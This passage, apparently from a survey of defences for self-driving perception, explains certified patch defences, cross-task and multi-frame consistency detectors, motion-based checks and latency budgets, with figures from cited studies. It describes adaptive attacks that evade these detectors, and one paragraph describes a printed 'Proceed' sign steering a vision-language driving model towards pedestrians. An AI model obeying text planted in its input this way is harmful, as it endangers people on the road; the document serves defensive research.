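A more direct way to disturb a patch is to cover it, but the patch's location is unknown. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) therefore covers one area of the image after another and compares the classifier's answers. Unlike NAPGuard, it needs no examples of patches, and it comes with a mathematical proof.

The software first needs a set of masks such that at least one of them completely covers the patch, wherever it is. If the patch is at most $p$ pixels wide and neighbouring masks start $s$ pixels apart, each mask has to be at least

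$$m = p + s - 1$$

pixels wide. Take a single row of six pixels and a patch two pixels wide. With masks that start at most two pixels apart, the required width is three. Masks over pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 4–6 are enough, because every pair of neighbouring pixels falls entirely within one of them. For real images, the same rule applies to height as well as width. Xiang and colleagues normally use 36 masks in a 6 × 6 grid.

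The algorithm then works in two rounds:

1. Cover the image with each mask in turn and classify the result. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they don't, find the most common answer and look at each mask that gave a different one. Keep that mask in place, add every mask in the set as a second one, and classify each result. If all the answers match the one that the first mask gave alone, return it.
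3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common answer from the first round.

Suppose a patch makes a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and the software has only three masks. Mask A covers the patch completely, while B and C don't. The classifier answers "stop" with A alone and "speed limit" with B or C alone. Because A's result differs from the majority, the software tests A by adding a second mask. A still covers the patch whichever second mask is used, so the classifier answers "stop" every time, and the software returns "stop".

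An attacker might design the patch so that B gives a third answer, "yield". The software would then test B as well. Adding A covers the patch and changes the answer to "stop", so B fails the test.

### Why a patch cannot change a certified answer

The proof applies to a clean image $x$ with the correct label $y$ if the classifier $F$ is right under every pair of masks:

$$F(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = y \quad \text{for all masks } m_0, m_1 \text{ in the set}$$

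The symbol $\odot$ means that the software blanks out the pixels under the mask. The two masks can be the same, so the condition includes single masks. Xiang and colleagues prove that if the condition holds, the algorithm returns $y$ however the attacker designs the patch and wherever they place it, as long as one of the masks can cover it.

Let $m^*$ be a mask that covers the patch. Once $m^*$ is in place, the attacked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the classifier's answer is $y$ whatever second mask the software adds. This rules out all three ways in which the algorithm could return a wrong answer:

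- All the first-round answers agree on a wrong label. This can't happen because $m^*$ gives $y$.
- A mask with a wrong answer passes the second round. This can't happen because one of the second masks is $m^*$, which changes the answer to $y$.
- The algorithm falls back on a wrong majority answer. In that case, $m^*$ disagreed with the majority, so the software tested it. All its second-round answers are $y$, so the algorithm would already have returned $y$.

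The argument holds however the attacker makes the patch, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence. With 36 masks, there are 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 pairs to check, counting each mask paired with itself. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that pass.

The best version had a certified accuracy of 62.1% on ImageNet against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. It classified 83.9% of unattacked images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same network without the defence. Smaller patches are easier to guard against than larger ones, and one patch is easier than two. In a test on 500 images, certified accuracy was 63.2% for one patch covering 2% of the pixels and 45.8% for two patches covering 1% each.

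### From a corrected answer to an alarm

PatchCleanser is designed to give the right answer, but a detector only has to report that something is wrong, which requires only the first round of masking. If the classifier labels the clean image correctly with any one mask applied, at least one of its answers for the attacked image is also correct. The answers therefore either all agree and are correct, or they disagree and the software can raise an alarm.

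An earlier method, *Minority Reports*, also uses masks to detect patches. When Xiang and colleagues ran it with the same masks, it reached a certified accuracy of up to 74.3% for a patch covering 2% of the image, because detection is easier to guarantee. They object that an attacker can make such a system raise constant alarms, which is a serious problem in a car without a human driver. A car with a safe fallback can tolerate some alarms, but someone could still use a sticker to make every passing car slow down.

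### Why traffic signs are hard to certify

In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), Saxena, Verma and colleagues applied PatchCleanser to 43 classes of German traffic signs. They assumed a square patch covering 2.4% of the picture and used the usual 36 masks. With normally trained classifiers, certified accuracy was only 1.7% for a small network and 4.8% for the larger ResNet-50.

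The masks have to be much bigger than the patch. For a patch of 5 × 5 pixels in a picture of 32 × 32, each mask measures 9 × 9, more than a quarter of the picture's width. A dog is still recognisable with that much hidden, but two speed limit signs may differ only in one digit near the centre. When Saxena and colleagues placed a single mask over the edge of a sign, the small network was wrong about 3% of the time. Each of the four central masks raised the error rate to between 50% and 59%. A sign loses its certificate if the network is wrong on any of the 666 pairs of masks, and none of the 651 speed limit signs in the test was certified.

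An alarm based on disagreement would fail for the same reason. If the small network misreads over half of all genuine signs with one mask at the center, but very few with a mask at the edge, its answers disagree for about half of all unaltered signs.

Saxena and colleagues left the defence unchanged and trained the classifier to cope with the masks. Their "mask-aware training" covers every training image with two masks from the defence's own set. The software picks one mask at random. Half of the time, it picks the other from the 16 masks nearest the centre, and otherwise from the whole set. The classifier has to learn to recognise the symbol from the parts that remain visible.

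| | Clean signs, no defence | Clean signs, with defence | Certified | Patched signs, no defence | Patched signs, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal training | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, mask-aware | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, normal training | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

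With normal training, the defence made the results on patched signs slightly worse because the network misread so many masked signs. After mask-aware training, the defence clearly improved those results. The patches in the last two columns were designed to fool the network without its defence, so a patch designed against the whole system might reduce the 85.7% further. The proof guarantees this figure can't fall below 60.0% on these test images, as long as the patch fits under a mask.

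A normally trained ResNet-50 with no defence misreads 0.8% of clean signs, while the mask-aware version with the defence misreads 6.3%, about eight times as many. On these figures, the defended system would read more signs correctly overall only if more than about 38% of the signs on the road had such patches. A misreading chosen by an attacker may be more dangerous than an accidental one, so overall accuracy isn't all that matters. But a car will rarely encounter a patched sign, so the method is more attractive as an additional check than as a replacement for the ordinary sign classifier.

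More training can't solve the problem completely, because if two masks together hide everything that distinguishes a 30 sign from an 80 sign, no classifier can label both correctly.

### What the proof leaves out

The guarantee depends on the assumed size of the patch. On a sign 75 centimetres wide that fills the picture, a square patch covering 2.4% of the area is about 12 centimetres wide. A larger sticker, or two small ones far apart, may not fit under any single mask. Developers can use bigger masks or sets of several masks, but these hide more of the sign and lower certified accuracy.

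Checking the certificate also requires knowing the correct label. Researchers have the labels for test images and can check all 666 pairs, but a car approaching an unknown sign can't tell whether that sign is among the 60% that the proof covers. Certified accuracy estimates how often the guarantee will hold on similar images. Saxena and colleagues measured it on 2,000 images, with one training run per network.

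The proof does not apply to small changes to every pixel, acoustic blur or electromagnetic interference, because these affect areas that no single mask covers. It also assumes that the classifier already has a picture of a sign. If a patch makes the object detector miss the sign, the classifier has no picture to classify. If someone puts up a false sign, the classifier may correctly report what it shows, but the car will still respond to a sign that shouldn't be there.

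The remaining obstacle is processing time. PatchCleanser took 672 milliseconds per ImageNet photograph in its most accurate setting. A car at 30 mph travels nine metres in that time. A faster setting with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell from about 62% to 44%. Xiang and colleagues suggest running the masked copies in parallel on several graphics cards or checking only some of the frames.

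## Comparing perception tasks and successive frames

A driving system usually extracts several kinds of information from the same image. One network draws boxes around cars and signs, another outlines them pixel by pixel, and a third estimates distances. On a normal frame, their outputs agree. An attack that fools one network often leaves another unaffected or fools it in a different way, so the outputs conflict. Successive frames allow a similar check, because a car that was ahead a tenth of a second ago should still be there. Sahu and colleagues trained AD² to compare raw images from overlapping cameras and successive time steps. A detector can also compare the outputs that perception networks already produce, which requires no examples of attacks.

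### Matching boxes with outlines

Chen and colleagues, who work at the chip maker Qualcomm, compare an object detector with an instance segmentation network, which outlines and labels each object separately. For every frame, their detector follows four steps:

1. Pair each box from the object detector with an object from the segmentation network at the same place. Two boxes count as being in the same place if their overlap is large enough, for example at least 50% of the total area they cover.
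2. Keep only the pairs with the same label.
3. Calculate what share of each network's objects has a match.
4. Combine the two shares into a consistency score and raise an alarm if it is below a threshold.

Two boxes 100 pixels square, offset horizontally by 20 pixels, share 8,000 of the 12,000 pixels they cover, or 67%, and count as a match. If the offset is 40 pixels, they share only 43% and don't count as a match.

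With $M$ matches, $N_{det}$ boxes and $N_{seg}$ outlined objects (masks), the score is the harmonic mean of the two shares:

$$C_{det} = \frac{M}{N_{det}}, \qquad C_{seg} = \frac{M}{N_{seg}}, \qquad C = \frac{2\,C_{det}\,C_{seg}}{C_{det} + C_{seg}} = \frac{2M}{N_{det} + N_{seg}}$$

Suppose a normal frame has 10 boxes, 8 masks and 7 matches. The matched share is 0.70 for boxes and 0.875 for masks, and the score, their harmonic mean, is 0.78. An attack then makes the object detector output 40 boxes, of which only 3 match one of the 8 masks. The shares fall to 0.075 and 0.375, and the score falls to 0.125. An ordinary average would be 0.225, but the harmonic mean stays closer to the lower share.

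The researchers tested the method on 1,000 images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes from varied places and weather. They used six object detectors and five segmentation networks, which gave 30 pairs. They attacked each of the 11 networks separately with 40 gradient steps and a perturbation bound of 16/255. Every pair had an AUC above 0.85, most were above 0.95, and the best reached 0.999. One of the best pairs flagged 99.9% of the images in one attacked set, but the paper gives no corresponding false positive rate.

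Running both networks and the comparison achieved 20 frames per second, which just fits a 50-millisecond step. A car that already runs both networks would only have to add the comparison. On the same hardware, RobustDet, a method for hardening object detectors, ran at 11 frames per second. It also reduced one object detector's mean average precision on clean images from 30.2% to 19.8%, and the hardened detector reached only 6.2% under attack.

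A weakness of the score is that it covers the whole frame. Suppose both networks find the same 20 objects, and a patch then hides one pedestrian from the object detector. The other 19 boxes still match, so the score falls only from 1 to 0.97. Clean images averaged 0.91 for one of the pairs, so such a small drop would be indistinguishable from normal variation. Chen and colleagues argue that their method works wherever the perturbation is, since any disagreement lowers the score, but one missing pedestrian may not lower it enough. Developers could treat every unmatched object as suspicious, but this would cause more false alarms.

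The researchers also tested the attack detector on a road. They printed a stop sign with an adversarial pattern from an earlier attack called ShapeShifter and drove a test car with a front camera towards it from 50 metres away. The object detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation network still found it, and the attack detector raised an alert. The car did not react because the software only logged the alert.

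A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, so an alert at 20 metres would leave it less than 0.4 seconds to start braking, and an alert at 25 metres would leave about 0.75 seconds. The test used one sign designed to fool only the object detector, and the researchers do not report how many false alarms occurred during the drive. If the sign was the only object in view, the score would have dropped from 1 to 0 when the detector lost it, which is the easiest case for this method.

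### Why similar networks made better pairs

The backbone of a network extracts features from an image, which other layers then use for a particular task. Chen and colleagues got their best results from pairing networks with similar backbones, although very different backbones would seem to make it less likely that one attack disrupts both networks.

An attack designed for one network carries over to a similar one. Adversarial images made to attack Faster R-CNN, an object detector with a ResNet-50 backbone, reduced its mean average precision from 30.2% to 0.18%. The same images reduced the precision of Mask R-CNN, a segmentation network with the same kind of backbone, from 19.8% to 1.5%. The precision of Mask2Former, which has a Swin backbone, fell less, from 21.0% to 9.4%.

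However, the two similar networks failed in different ways. Faster R-CNN reported many more false riders and motorcycles than Mask R-CNN, and the false objects differed in size. Two failing networks rarely report the same false object in the same place, so the number of matches fell close to zero. The outputs of similar networks also agreed more on clean images because the networks extract similar features, which widened the gap between scores on clean and attacked images.

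The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the backbone. Mask2Former predicted many nonexistent objects even on clean images, which lowers the normal score of every pair that includes it. The attack was also less effective against the two networks with Swin backbones, which kept a precision of 1.5% and 2.8% when attacked directly, while the precision of the other nine fell to 0.18% or less. Some of the weaker results may therefore come from these two networks rather than from a mismatch between backbones.

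The advice to use similar backbones also assumes that the attacker targets only one task. Chen and colleagues note that separate backbones may be more secure, and an attacker could presumably fool both networks more easily if their backbones were similar.

### An attacker who targets both tasks

Chen and colleagues tested two such attacks. The joint attack increases the errors of both networks at once. The adaptive attack also tries to make their outputs agree, by maximising

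$$L = \beta\, L_{con} + (1 - \beta)(L_{det} + L_{seg})$$

$L_{det}$ and $L_{seg}$ measure the two networks' errors, and $L_{con}$ measures how similar their lists of candidate objects are. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on agreement.

| | Average consistency score | Object detector's precision | Segmentation network's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.91 | 29.8% | 19.8% |
| Attack on the object detector | 0.10 | 0.04% | 7.1% |
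| Attack on the segmentation network | 0.06 | 18.2% | 0.01% |
| Joint attack | 0.34 | 0.12% | 0.37% |
| Adaptive attack | 0.52 | 1.2% | 2.7% |

Even with $\beta$ at 0.995, the detector's AUC was 0.95, and the researchers conclude that the detector is effective against adaptive attacks. But the adaptive attack also ruined both networks' output, so when such an image passes the detector, the car has no correct result from either task, whereas an attack on one task often leaves the other partly usable. An average score of 0.52 would pass a threshold of 0.5, and a higher threshold would catch more of these attacks but raise more false alarms.

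The AUC fell steadily as $\beta$ rose, and the researchers think the formula they used for the attack could be improved, so 0.95 may not be the worst case. The precision figures match a pair with different backbones, RetinaNet with a transformer backbone and Mask R-CNN with ResNet-50, so the result doesn't show how the recommended pairs would perform. Hiding only one pedestrian is easier for an attacker, because nearly all of the boxes and masks can stay as they are.

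### Comparing edges

Object matching provides no information when neither network finds anything, as on an empty road. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar et al., 2022) compares edges instead. Its network takes one image and produces a depth map, which gives a distance for every pixel, and a semantic segmentation, which gives every pixel a class. The outline of a parked car should appear in the image as a change of colour, in the depth map as a jump in distance, and in the segmentation as a change of class.

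The detector finds edges by comparing neighbouring pixels. It then calculates the structural similarity (SSIM) of each pair of edge maps, a standard measure that compares small areas instead of single pixels. For edge maps $e_a$ and $e_b$, it checks whether

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(e_a, e_b) < \theta_{ab}$$

The developers choose each threshold $\theta_{ab}$ from clean images. The detector raises an alarm if at least two of the three comparisons (image with depth, image with segmentation, and depth with segmentation) fall below their thresholds.

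Klingner and colleagues tested it on two sets of street images, KITTI and Cityscapes, with a false positive rate of 5%. The strength in the table is the typical change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Share flagged, by strength | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, one gradient step | 11% | 42% | 97% | 100% |
| KITTI, repeated gradient steps | 5% | 31% | 71% | 96% |
| KITTI, random noise | 12% | 49% | 96% | 100% |
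| Cityscapes, one gradient step | 43% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cityscapes, repeated gradient steps | 37% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Cityscapes, random noise | 49% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

At strength 2 on KITTI, the detector flagged the repeated attack no more often than clean images. Klingner and colleagues acknowledge that this attack can badly mislead the network at strengths up to 4 without being detected. They suggest hardening the network against weak perturbations and using the detector for stronger ones.

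The detector also flagged random noise about as often as attacks. The researchers intended this because they count noise as a perturbation, but in a car it could cause false alarms on grainy night images. The 5% false positive rate on clean images is also too high for a car. The system ran at 20 frames per second on a Tesla P100 graphics card.

On Cityscapes, most of the detection performance came from comparing the image with the depth map. This comparison alone detected 73% of one-step attacks, averaged over six attack strengths, and the vote among all three comparisons detected 75%. Without extra training to align the network's edges on clean images, the vote detected 70%.

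Each comparison covers the whole image, so a small patch may change the result too little to be detected. Klingner and colleagues suggest checking sections of the image separately. Chen and colleagues developed their object matching partly to overcome this weakness, but a single hidden object also has little effect on their score.

The edge detector seemed to do better than object matching against an attacker who knew about the defense. The researchers added a term to the attack that rewards consistent edges, and the detection rate hardly changed. At attack strength 8 on KITTI, it was 74% without the term and 76% or 77% with it, depending on the term's weight. They conclude that full knowledge of the detector doesn't help an attacker, but they tried only two weights, and the added term only approximates the detector's calculation. An attacker could also keep the attack strength low.

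### Voting over several frames

A sticker on a sign stays in view for many frames, so a detector can check each frame and combine the results. Kaur and colleagues did this with VisionGuard, which compares a classifier's outputs for an image and an altered copy of it. Their version raises an alarm if at least half of the recent frames of a sign look adversarial.

Suppose a detector flags each frame with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that it flags at least three of five frames is

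$$P_5(p) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

If the detector catches 80% of attacked frames, the three terms are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, so the vote catches 94% of attacks. If it wrongly flags 5% of normal frames, the vote reduces the false positive rate to about 0.12%. At 20 frames per second, with a vote after every frame, false alarms fall from 3,600 an hour to about 83.

As with the conformal p-values, correlation between successive frames weakens this result. As a simple model, suppose that with probability $r$ all five frames give the same result, and that otherwise they are independent. The correlation between any two results is then $r$, and the vote flags a sequence with probability

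$$r\,p + (1-r)\,P_5(p)$$

| Correlation $r$ | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% | 0.12% |
| 0.1 | 92.8% | 0.60% |
| 0.5 | 87.1% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 80% | 5% |

A correlation of only 0.1 between frames makes false alarms five times as common but barely changes the share of attacks caught. Developers who assume frames are independent would therefore mainly underestimate the false alarm rate.

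Kaur and colleagues filmed clean and stickered signs with a smartphone at 30 frames per second, starting about 15 metres away. The table shows the share of frames that VisionGuard labelled correctly.

| Sign | Single frame | Vote over 10 frames | Vote over 30 frames | Vote over all frames so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | 87.4% | 88.6% | 90.4% | 93.0% |
| Clean speed limit sign | 85.4% | 87.4% | 95.8% | 98.6% |
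| Clean yield sign | 92.6% | 97.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stickered stop sign | 97.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Stickered speed limit sign | 95.8% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Stickered yield sign | 86.3% | 89.8% | 90.2% | 83.3% |

Voting over successive frames usually helped, but far less than it would have if errors in different frames were independent. On clean stop signs, VisionGuard wrongly flagged 12.6% of single frames. Voting over ten frames reduced this only to 11.4%, whereas with independent errors it would have fallen below 1%. The errors were evidently concentrated in certain videos or parts of videos.

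The researchers prove that voting beats a single frame if the results are independent, the single-frame accuracy $\hat{p}$ is above 50%, and the number of frames $L$ satisfies

$$L > \frac{2\,\big[\ln 2 - \ln(1 - \hat{p})\big]}{(2\hat{p} - 1)^2}$$

The condition requires 13 frames at 80% per-frame accuracy and 81 at 60%. The paper's example for 60% gives about 40, half of what its formula gives. The condition is conservative, because three independent frames already raise accuracy from 80% to about 90%.

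Voting across frames usually makes a detector worse if its accuracy on single frames is below 50%. Another detector in the same study, which smooths the image before comparing outputs, correctly flagged only 34% of single frames showing speed limit signs with stickers. With a vote over all frames so far, that rate fell to 11.2%.

Voting also takes time. A 30-frame vote needs at least 15 flagged frames, which takes half a second at 30 frames per second. A car at 30 mph travels almost seven metres in that time.

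*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) proposes a stricter rule, raising an alarm only if the detector flags every frame for longer than the tracker would keep a lost object, on the grounds that a shorter attack wouldn't make the car lose track of anything. With five independent frames and the same single-frame rates as before, this rule would produce a false alarm in about one sequence in three million but would catch only 33% of attacks.

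Both rules fail against an intermittent attack. In Sahu and colleagues' simulations, blurring one frame in 11 was enough to make Transfuser drive dangerously. Any five successive frames contain at most one blurred frame, so the vote would never flag the attack, even if the single-frame detector were perfect. The argument about trackers doesn't necessarily apply to Transfuser, because it is an end-to-end system.

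### Objects that do not move as their label implies

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, a detector that checks whether an object's movement over time fits its label, without examining pixels. It is meant for misclassification attacks. In one such attack, a screen on the back of a car makes the object detector in the car behind report a person, which could cause that car to brake hard on a motorway.

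PercepGuard takes the sequence of boxes that the tracker has linked to one object. Each box $b_i$ consists of four numbers: the horizontal and vertical position of its centre, its height and its width. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, updates a summary $g_i$ after each box:

$$g_i = R(b_i,\, g_{i-1})$$

A final layer uses the summary to predict the object's class. A pedestrian's box is usually tall, narrow and near the edge of the frame, while the box of a car ahead is wider and often stays near the centre. After at least five frames, PercepGuard raises an alarm if its prediction differs from the object detector's label.

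Man and colleagues trained the network on normal tracks of bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks from BDD100K. It wrongly flagged 5% of normal tracks, which averages one false alarm on a street with 20 tracked objects. They then tested patches designed to get a car classified as a person. The images were 416 pixels wide.

| Attack | Share caught | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker unaware of PercepGuard, patches of 20 to 60 pixels | 99.6–100% | BDD100K |
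| Aware attacker, 20-pixel patch | 98.7% | BDD100K |
| Aware attacker, 60-pixel patch | 85.7% | BDD100K |
| Aware attacker, 60-pixel patch, with speed data | 99.4% | CARLA simulator |
| Aware attacker, projection over more than half the image | 42.4% | BDD100K |
| The same kind of projection, with speed data | 96.9% | CARLA simulator |

An attacker who knows about PercepGuard has to change the shape or movement of the bounding box as well as the label. A larger patch makes this easier, and a projector that can alter the ground and surrounding objects makes it easier still.

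Speed data helps because the same movement in an image can have two explanations. When a car follows another at 30 mph, the one in front stays near the centre of the frame, as does a person standing in front of a stopped car. If an attacker has made the bounding box tall and narrow, the image alone may not distinguish the two cases, but the car's own speed does. Man and colleagues therefore gave the recurrent network both the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object.

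The car's own speed was more useful than its relative speed. PercepGuard caught 97.9% of simulated attacks when the attacker could also falsify the relative speed, 85.3% when the attacker could falsify the car's own speed, and 72.7% when the attacker could falsify both. Relative speed adds less because the network can partly infer it from how fast the box grows or shrinks. The benefit of speed data is hard to measure exactly from these tests because the results without it come from real videos and the results with it come from a simulator.

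The researchers say that five frames are enough for PercepGuard to detect an attack, which would take 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. But the training and test videos had only five frames per second, so five frames covered about a second of movement. Objects move much less in 0.17 seconds, so PercepGuard may need more than five frames from a faster camera.

For the road tests, the team mounted a 40-inch screen on the back of a vehicle and followed it with a dashboard camera. They also used a projector. Some videos showed pictures of people or stop signs, and others showed adversarial patches. With speed data, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. The two it missed were pictures of people shown when both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible walking speed.

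The road tests covered weaker attacks than the simulations. Even before detection was applied, the attacks designed to pass PercepGuard changed the label in only 45.5% of cases with the screen and 20% with the projector. Man and colleagues estimate that a screen large enough to produce the 60-pixel patch would cost about $40,000.

PercepGuard did less well when another team tested it. In *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), it got an F1 score of 0.781 on 147 attacked sequences in which an object detector mistook cars for pedestrians. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of attacks caught and the share of alarms that are correct. A detector with a 99% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate would score about 0.97 on equal numbers of normal and attacked sequences. The paper was comparing PercepGuard with its own method, which scored between 0.812 and 0.834.

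### Attacks that stay consistent

PercepGuard can't detect an attack that leaves the object's label and general movement plausible. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that moves an object's boxes slightly so that the car predicts the wrong path for it. PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes. The attack works through lidar, but a camera attack that shifted the boxes as slightly would presumably evade PercepGuard too.

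*FlyTrap* (2025) reports a similar failure with drones that follow a target by camera. PercepGuard detected the basic attack at a high rate but caught a refined version only 2.8% of the time on average. That is lower than its 5% false alarm rate on normal tracks in driving videos, although its false alarm rate was also lower on the drone videos.

Checking more properties makes such attacks harder. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) presents a later detector from largely the same group. It reports that attackers who knew about the detector needed perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on object tracking.

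Some attacks deliberately disrupt the continuity between frames. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) describes one that alters moving parts of driving videos so that a network's features for successive frames become less alike. On BDD100K, the attack had a 71% success rate against Video-LLaVA, a general-purpose model that answers questions about videos, compared with 32.6% for a version that ignored time. Success was judged by how few words the model's answers before and after the attack shared, so the figures don't measure unsafe driving. A detector that checks continuity between frames might catch this attack.

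A printed sign with misleading text would probably pass all of these checks. Suppose a sign reads "Proceed" and makes a vision-language model drive towards pedestrians, as in the experiments by Burbano and colleagues. The object detector and the segmentation network can both correctly find the sign. Its edges match in the image, depth map and segmentation, and it moves through the frame like any other fixed object. The error occurs later, when the model treats the words as an instruction. To catch it, an attack detector would have to compare the chosen action with the rest of the scene, for example by checking whether the model has chosen to drive on while the object detector reports a pedestrian in the car's path.

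## From alarm to safe action in time

A correct alarm can still come too late. After the camera records a frame, the software has to process it, confirm that something is wrong and choose a response, and then the brakes have to act. Meanwhile, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 1.4 metres every 100 milliseconds.

### Where the time goes

For a car that travels at speed $v$ and brakes with deceleration $a$, the distance from the exposure of the frame to standstill is

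$$D = v\,(t_{\text{plan}} + t_{\text{confirm}} + t_{\text{act}}) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $t_{\text{plan}}$ is the time between the camera exposure and a new driving plan, $t_{\text{confirm}}$ is any extra wait to make sure the alarm is real, and $t_{\text{act}}$ is the delay before the car's hardware responds to a command.

*An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (2026) gives a production target of about 350 milliseconds for the first of these. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) estimates the last at about 270 milliseconds for steering on a remotely driven car. Brakes may respond faster or slower. The delays come from different vehicles, so their sum is only an illustration.

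| Stage at 50 km/h | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to new plan | 350 ms | 4.9 m |
| Wait of three frames at 20 frames per second | 150 ms | 2.1 m |
| Delay before the hardware responds | 270 ms | 3.8 m |
| Braking at 6 metres per second squared | 2.3 s | 16.1 m |
| Total | about 3.1 s | about 27 m |

A detector adds nothing to this total if it runs in parallel and finishes before the planner, but it adds its whole running time if the image has to wait for it. In that case, VisionGuard's 80 milliseconds for a large photograph would add 1.1 metres to the distance the car travels.

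A system's frame rate doesn't determine its delay. The system with the 350-millisecond target starts a new frame every 100 milliseconds, so it works on several frames at once, each at a different stage. At that frame rate, waiting for three frames takes 300 milliseconds, during which the car travels 4.2 metres.

Neural networks may account for only a small part of the delay. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) measured an average of 522 milliseconds from perception to decision on a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. Passing messages between programs took 369 milliseconds of that. Faster message passing cut the total to 290 milliseconds, and a car at 40 mph travels about four metres in the time saved. *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) measured a median delay of 59.5 milliseconds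 from image capture to motor command on a miniature car, of which the neural network took only 2.5 milliseconds.

Most published detector speeds cover only the calculation. A detector that runs as a separate program also has to receive the images and send its alarm, possibly through the same slow message system. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) therefore recommends measuring the whole chain, including preparing the images and synchronising the sensors.

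### Recovering a sign that vanishes

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence built around the delay between alarm and response. It protects an object detector against patches that hide real objects, and adds almost no processing time while nothing looks wrong. When a tracked object suddenly disappears, the software runs extra object detectors to find it again.

The alarm comes from a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object. For each object, the filter stores the position, width and height of its box and how fast each of them is changing. It predicts the next value and then corrects the prediction with what the object detector finds. For the width $w$, with time counted in frames, this gives

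$$\hat{w}_t = w_{t-1} + \dot{w}_{t-1}, \qquad w_t = \hat{w}_t + K\,(z_t - \hat{w}_t)$$

The measured width is $z_t$, and $K$, between 0 and 1, is the weight the filter gives it. Suppose a stop sign's box is 40 pixels wide and grows by two pixels per frame, so the filter predicts 42. If the object detector measures 43 and $K$ is 0.5, the filter estimates 42.5. If the object detector finds nothing, the filter uses its prediction.

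Objects usually leave the picture gradually. A receding car shrinks, and a sign at the edge of the frame loses visible width before it goes. A sign that was growing and then vanishes in the middle of the picture fits neither pattern. AdROD's response has four steps:

1. Put the vanished object on a watch list and keep predicting where its box should be.
2. If the object detector finds it again within three frames, treat the gap as an ordinary lapse.
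3. Otherwise, generate a new object detector at random, run it on the frame and accept only boxes that match a watched object's predicted position. Repeat with another one, up to ten times, until all the watched objects are back.
4. If the search keeps failing for long enough, issue a warning and stop running the extra object detectors.

The random object detectors are variations on the original. For each layer with weights $\Theta$, a small network turns random numbers into two narrow matrices $B$ and $A$, and the software uses

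$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA$$

The first matrix has only four columns, and the second has only four rows. For a layer with 256 × 256 weights, they contain 2,048 numbers, compared with 65,536 in the full layer. This makes it practical to produce new object detectors for every frame. The same random numbers also determine how the software shuffles the pixels within each 4 × 4 block, and each object detector learns in training to handle its own shuffling. An attacker can't know which variations the car will use, so a patch has to work against many of them.

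Varying both the weights and the shuffling defends against the patch better than varying either alone. In a test on photographs of stop signs, the patch succeeded in 61.3% of images when only the weights varied, 49.8% when only the shuffling varied, and 19.5% when both did. Pooling the boxes from all the random object detectors added many false ones, and the mean average precision on clean images fell from 56.2% to 42.4%. AdROD avoids most of this problem by accepting only boxes where a lost object should be.

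### The price of waiting three frames

On a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for vehicles and robots, the original object detector takes about 14 milliseconds per image. AdROD takes 1.03 times as long when idle and an average of 5.08 times as long under attack, or 13.9 frames per second. If $k$ is the number of random object detectors that run and $\lambda$ is the original's time per image, the cost under attack is

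$$T = (1.21\,k + 1.03)\,\lambda$$

The average of 5.08 therefore corresponds to between three and four extra object detectors per frame. If all ten run, the time rises to about 186 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.6 metres. AdROD is slowest when the attack is hardest to counter, because all ten run when the first nine fail to find every missing object.

Wu and colleagues consider 13.9 frames per second fast enough because it meets a 100-millisecond limit that earlier research set for perception. That rate would be too slow for a driving system that needs a result every 50 milliseconds.

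The researchers tested three waiting times with a printed patch on a stop sign, filmed from a vehicle approaching from 20 metres away. Without a defence, the patch had no effect beyond 12 metres, but it worked in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres and in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. With AdROD, the patch worked in 3.3% of frames after a wait of one frame, 5.8% after three and 7.9% after five. The one-frame setting started the extra object detectors at almost every momentary lapse, so the researchers chose three frames.

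A version that runs ten random object detectors on every frame, with no wait, reduced the attack's success to 2.5%. It takes 13.1 times as long as the original and processes only 5.4 frames per second.

The defence did considerably worse on another organisation's vehicle, whose wide-view camera made the sign look smaller. The camera recorded the approach at 20 km/h and 10 frames per second. Two versions of the patch succeeded in 76% and 72% of frames without a defence, and in about 34% with on-demand AdROD. A car might still stop in time, because it doesn't need to detect the sign in every frame.

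### Stopping at the line

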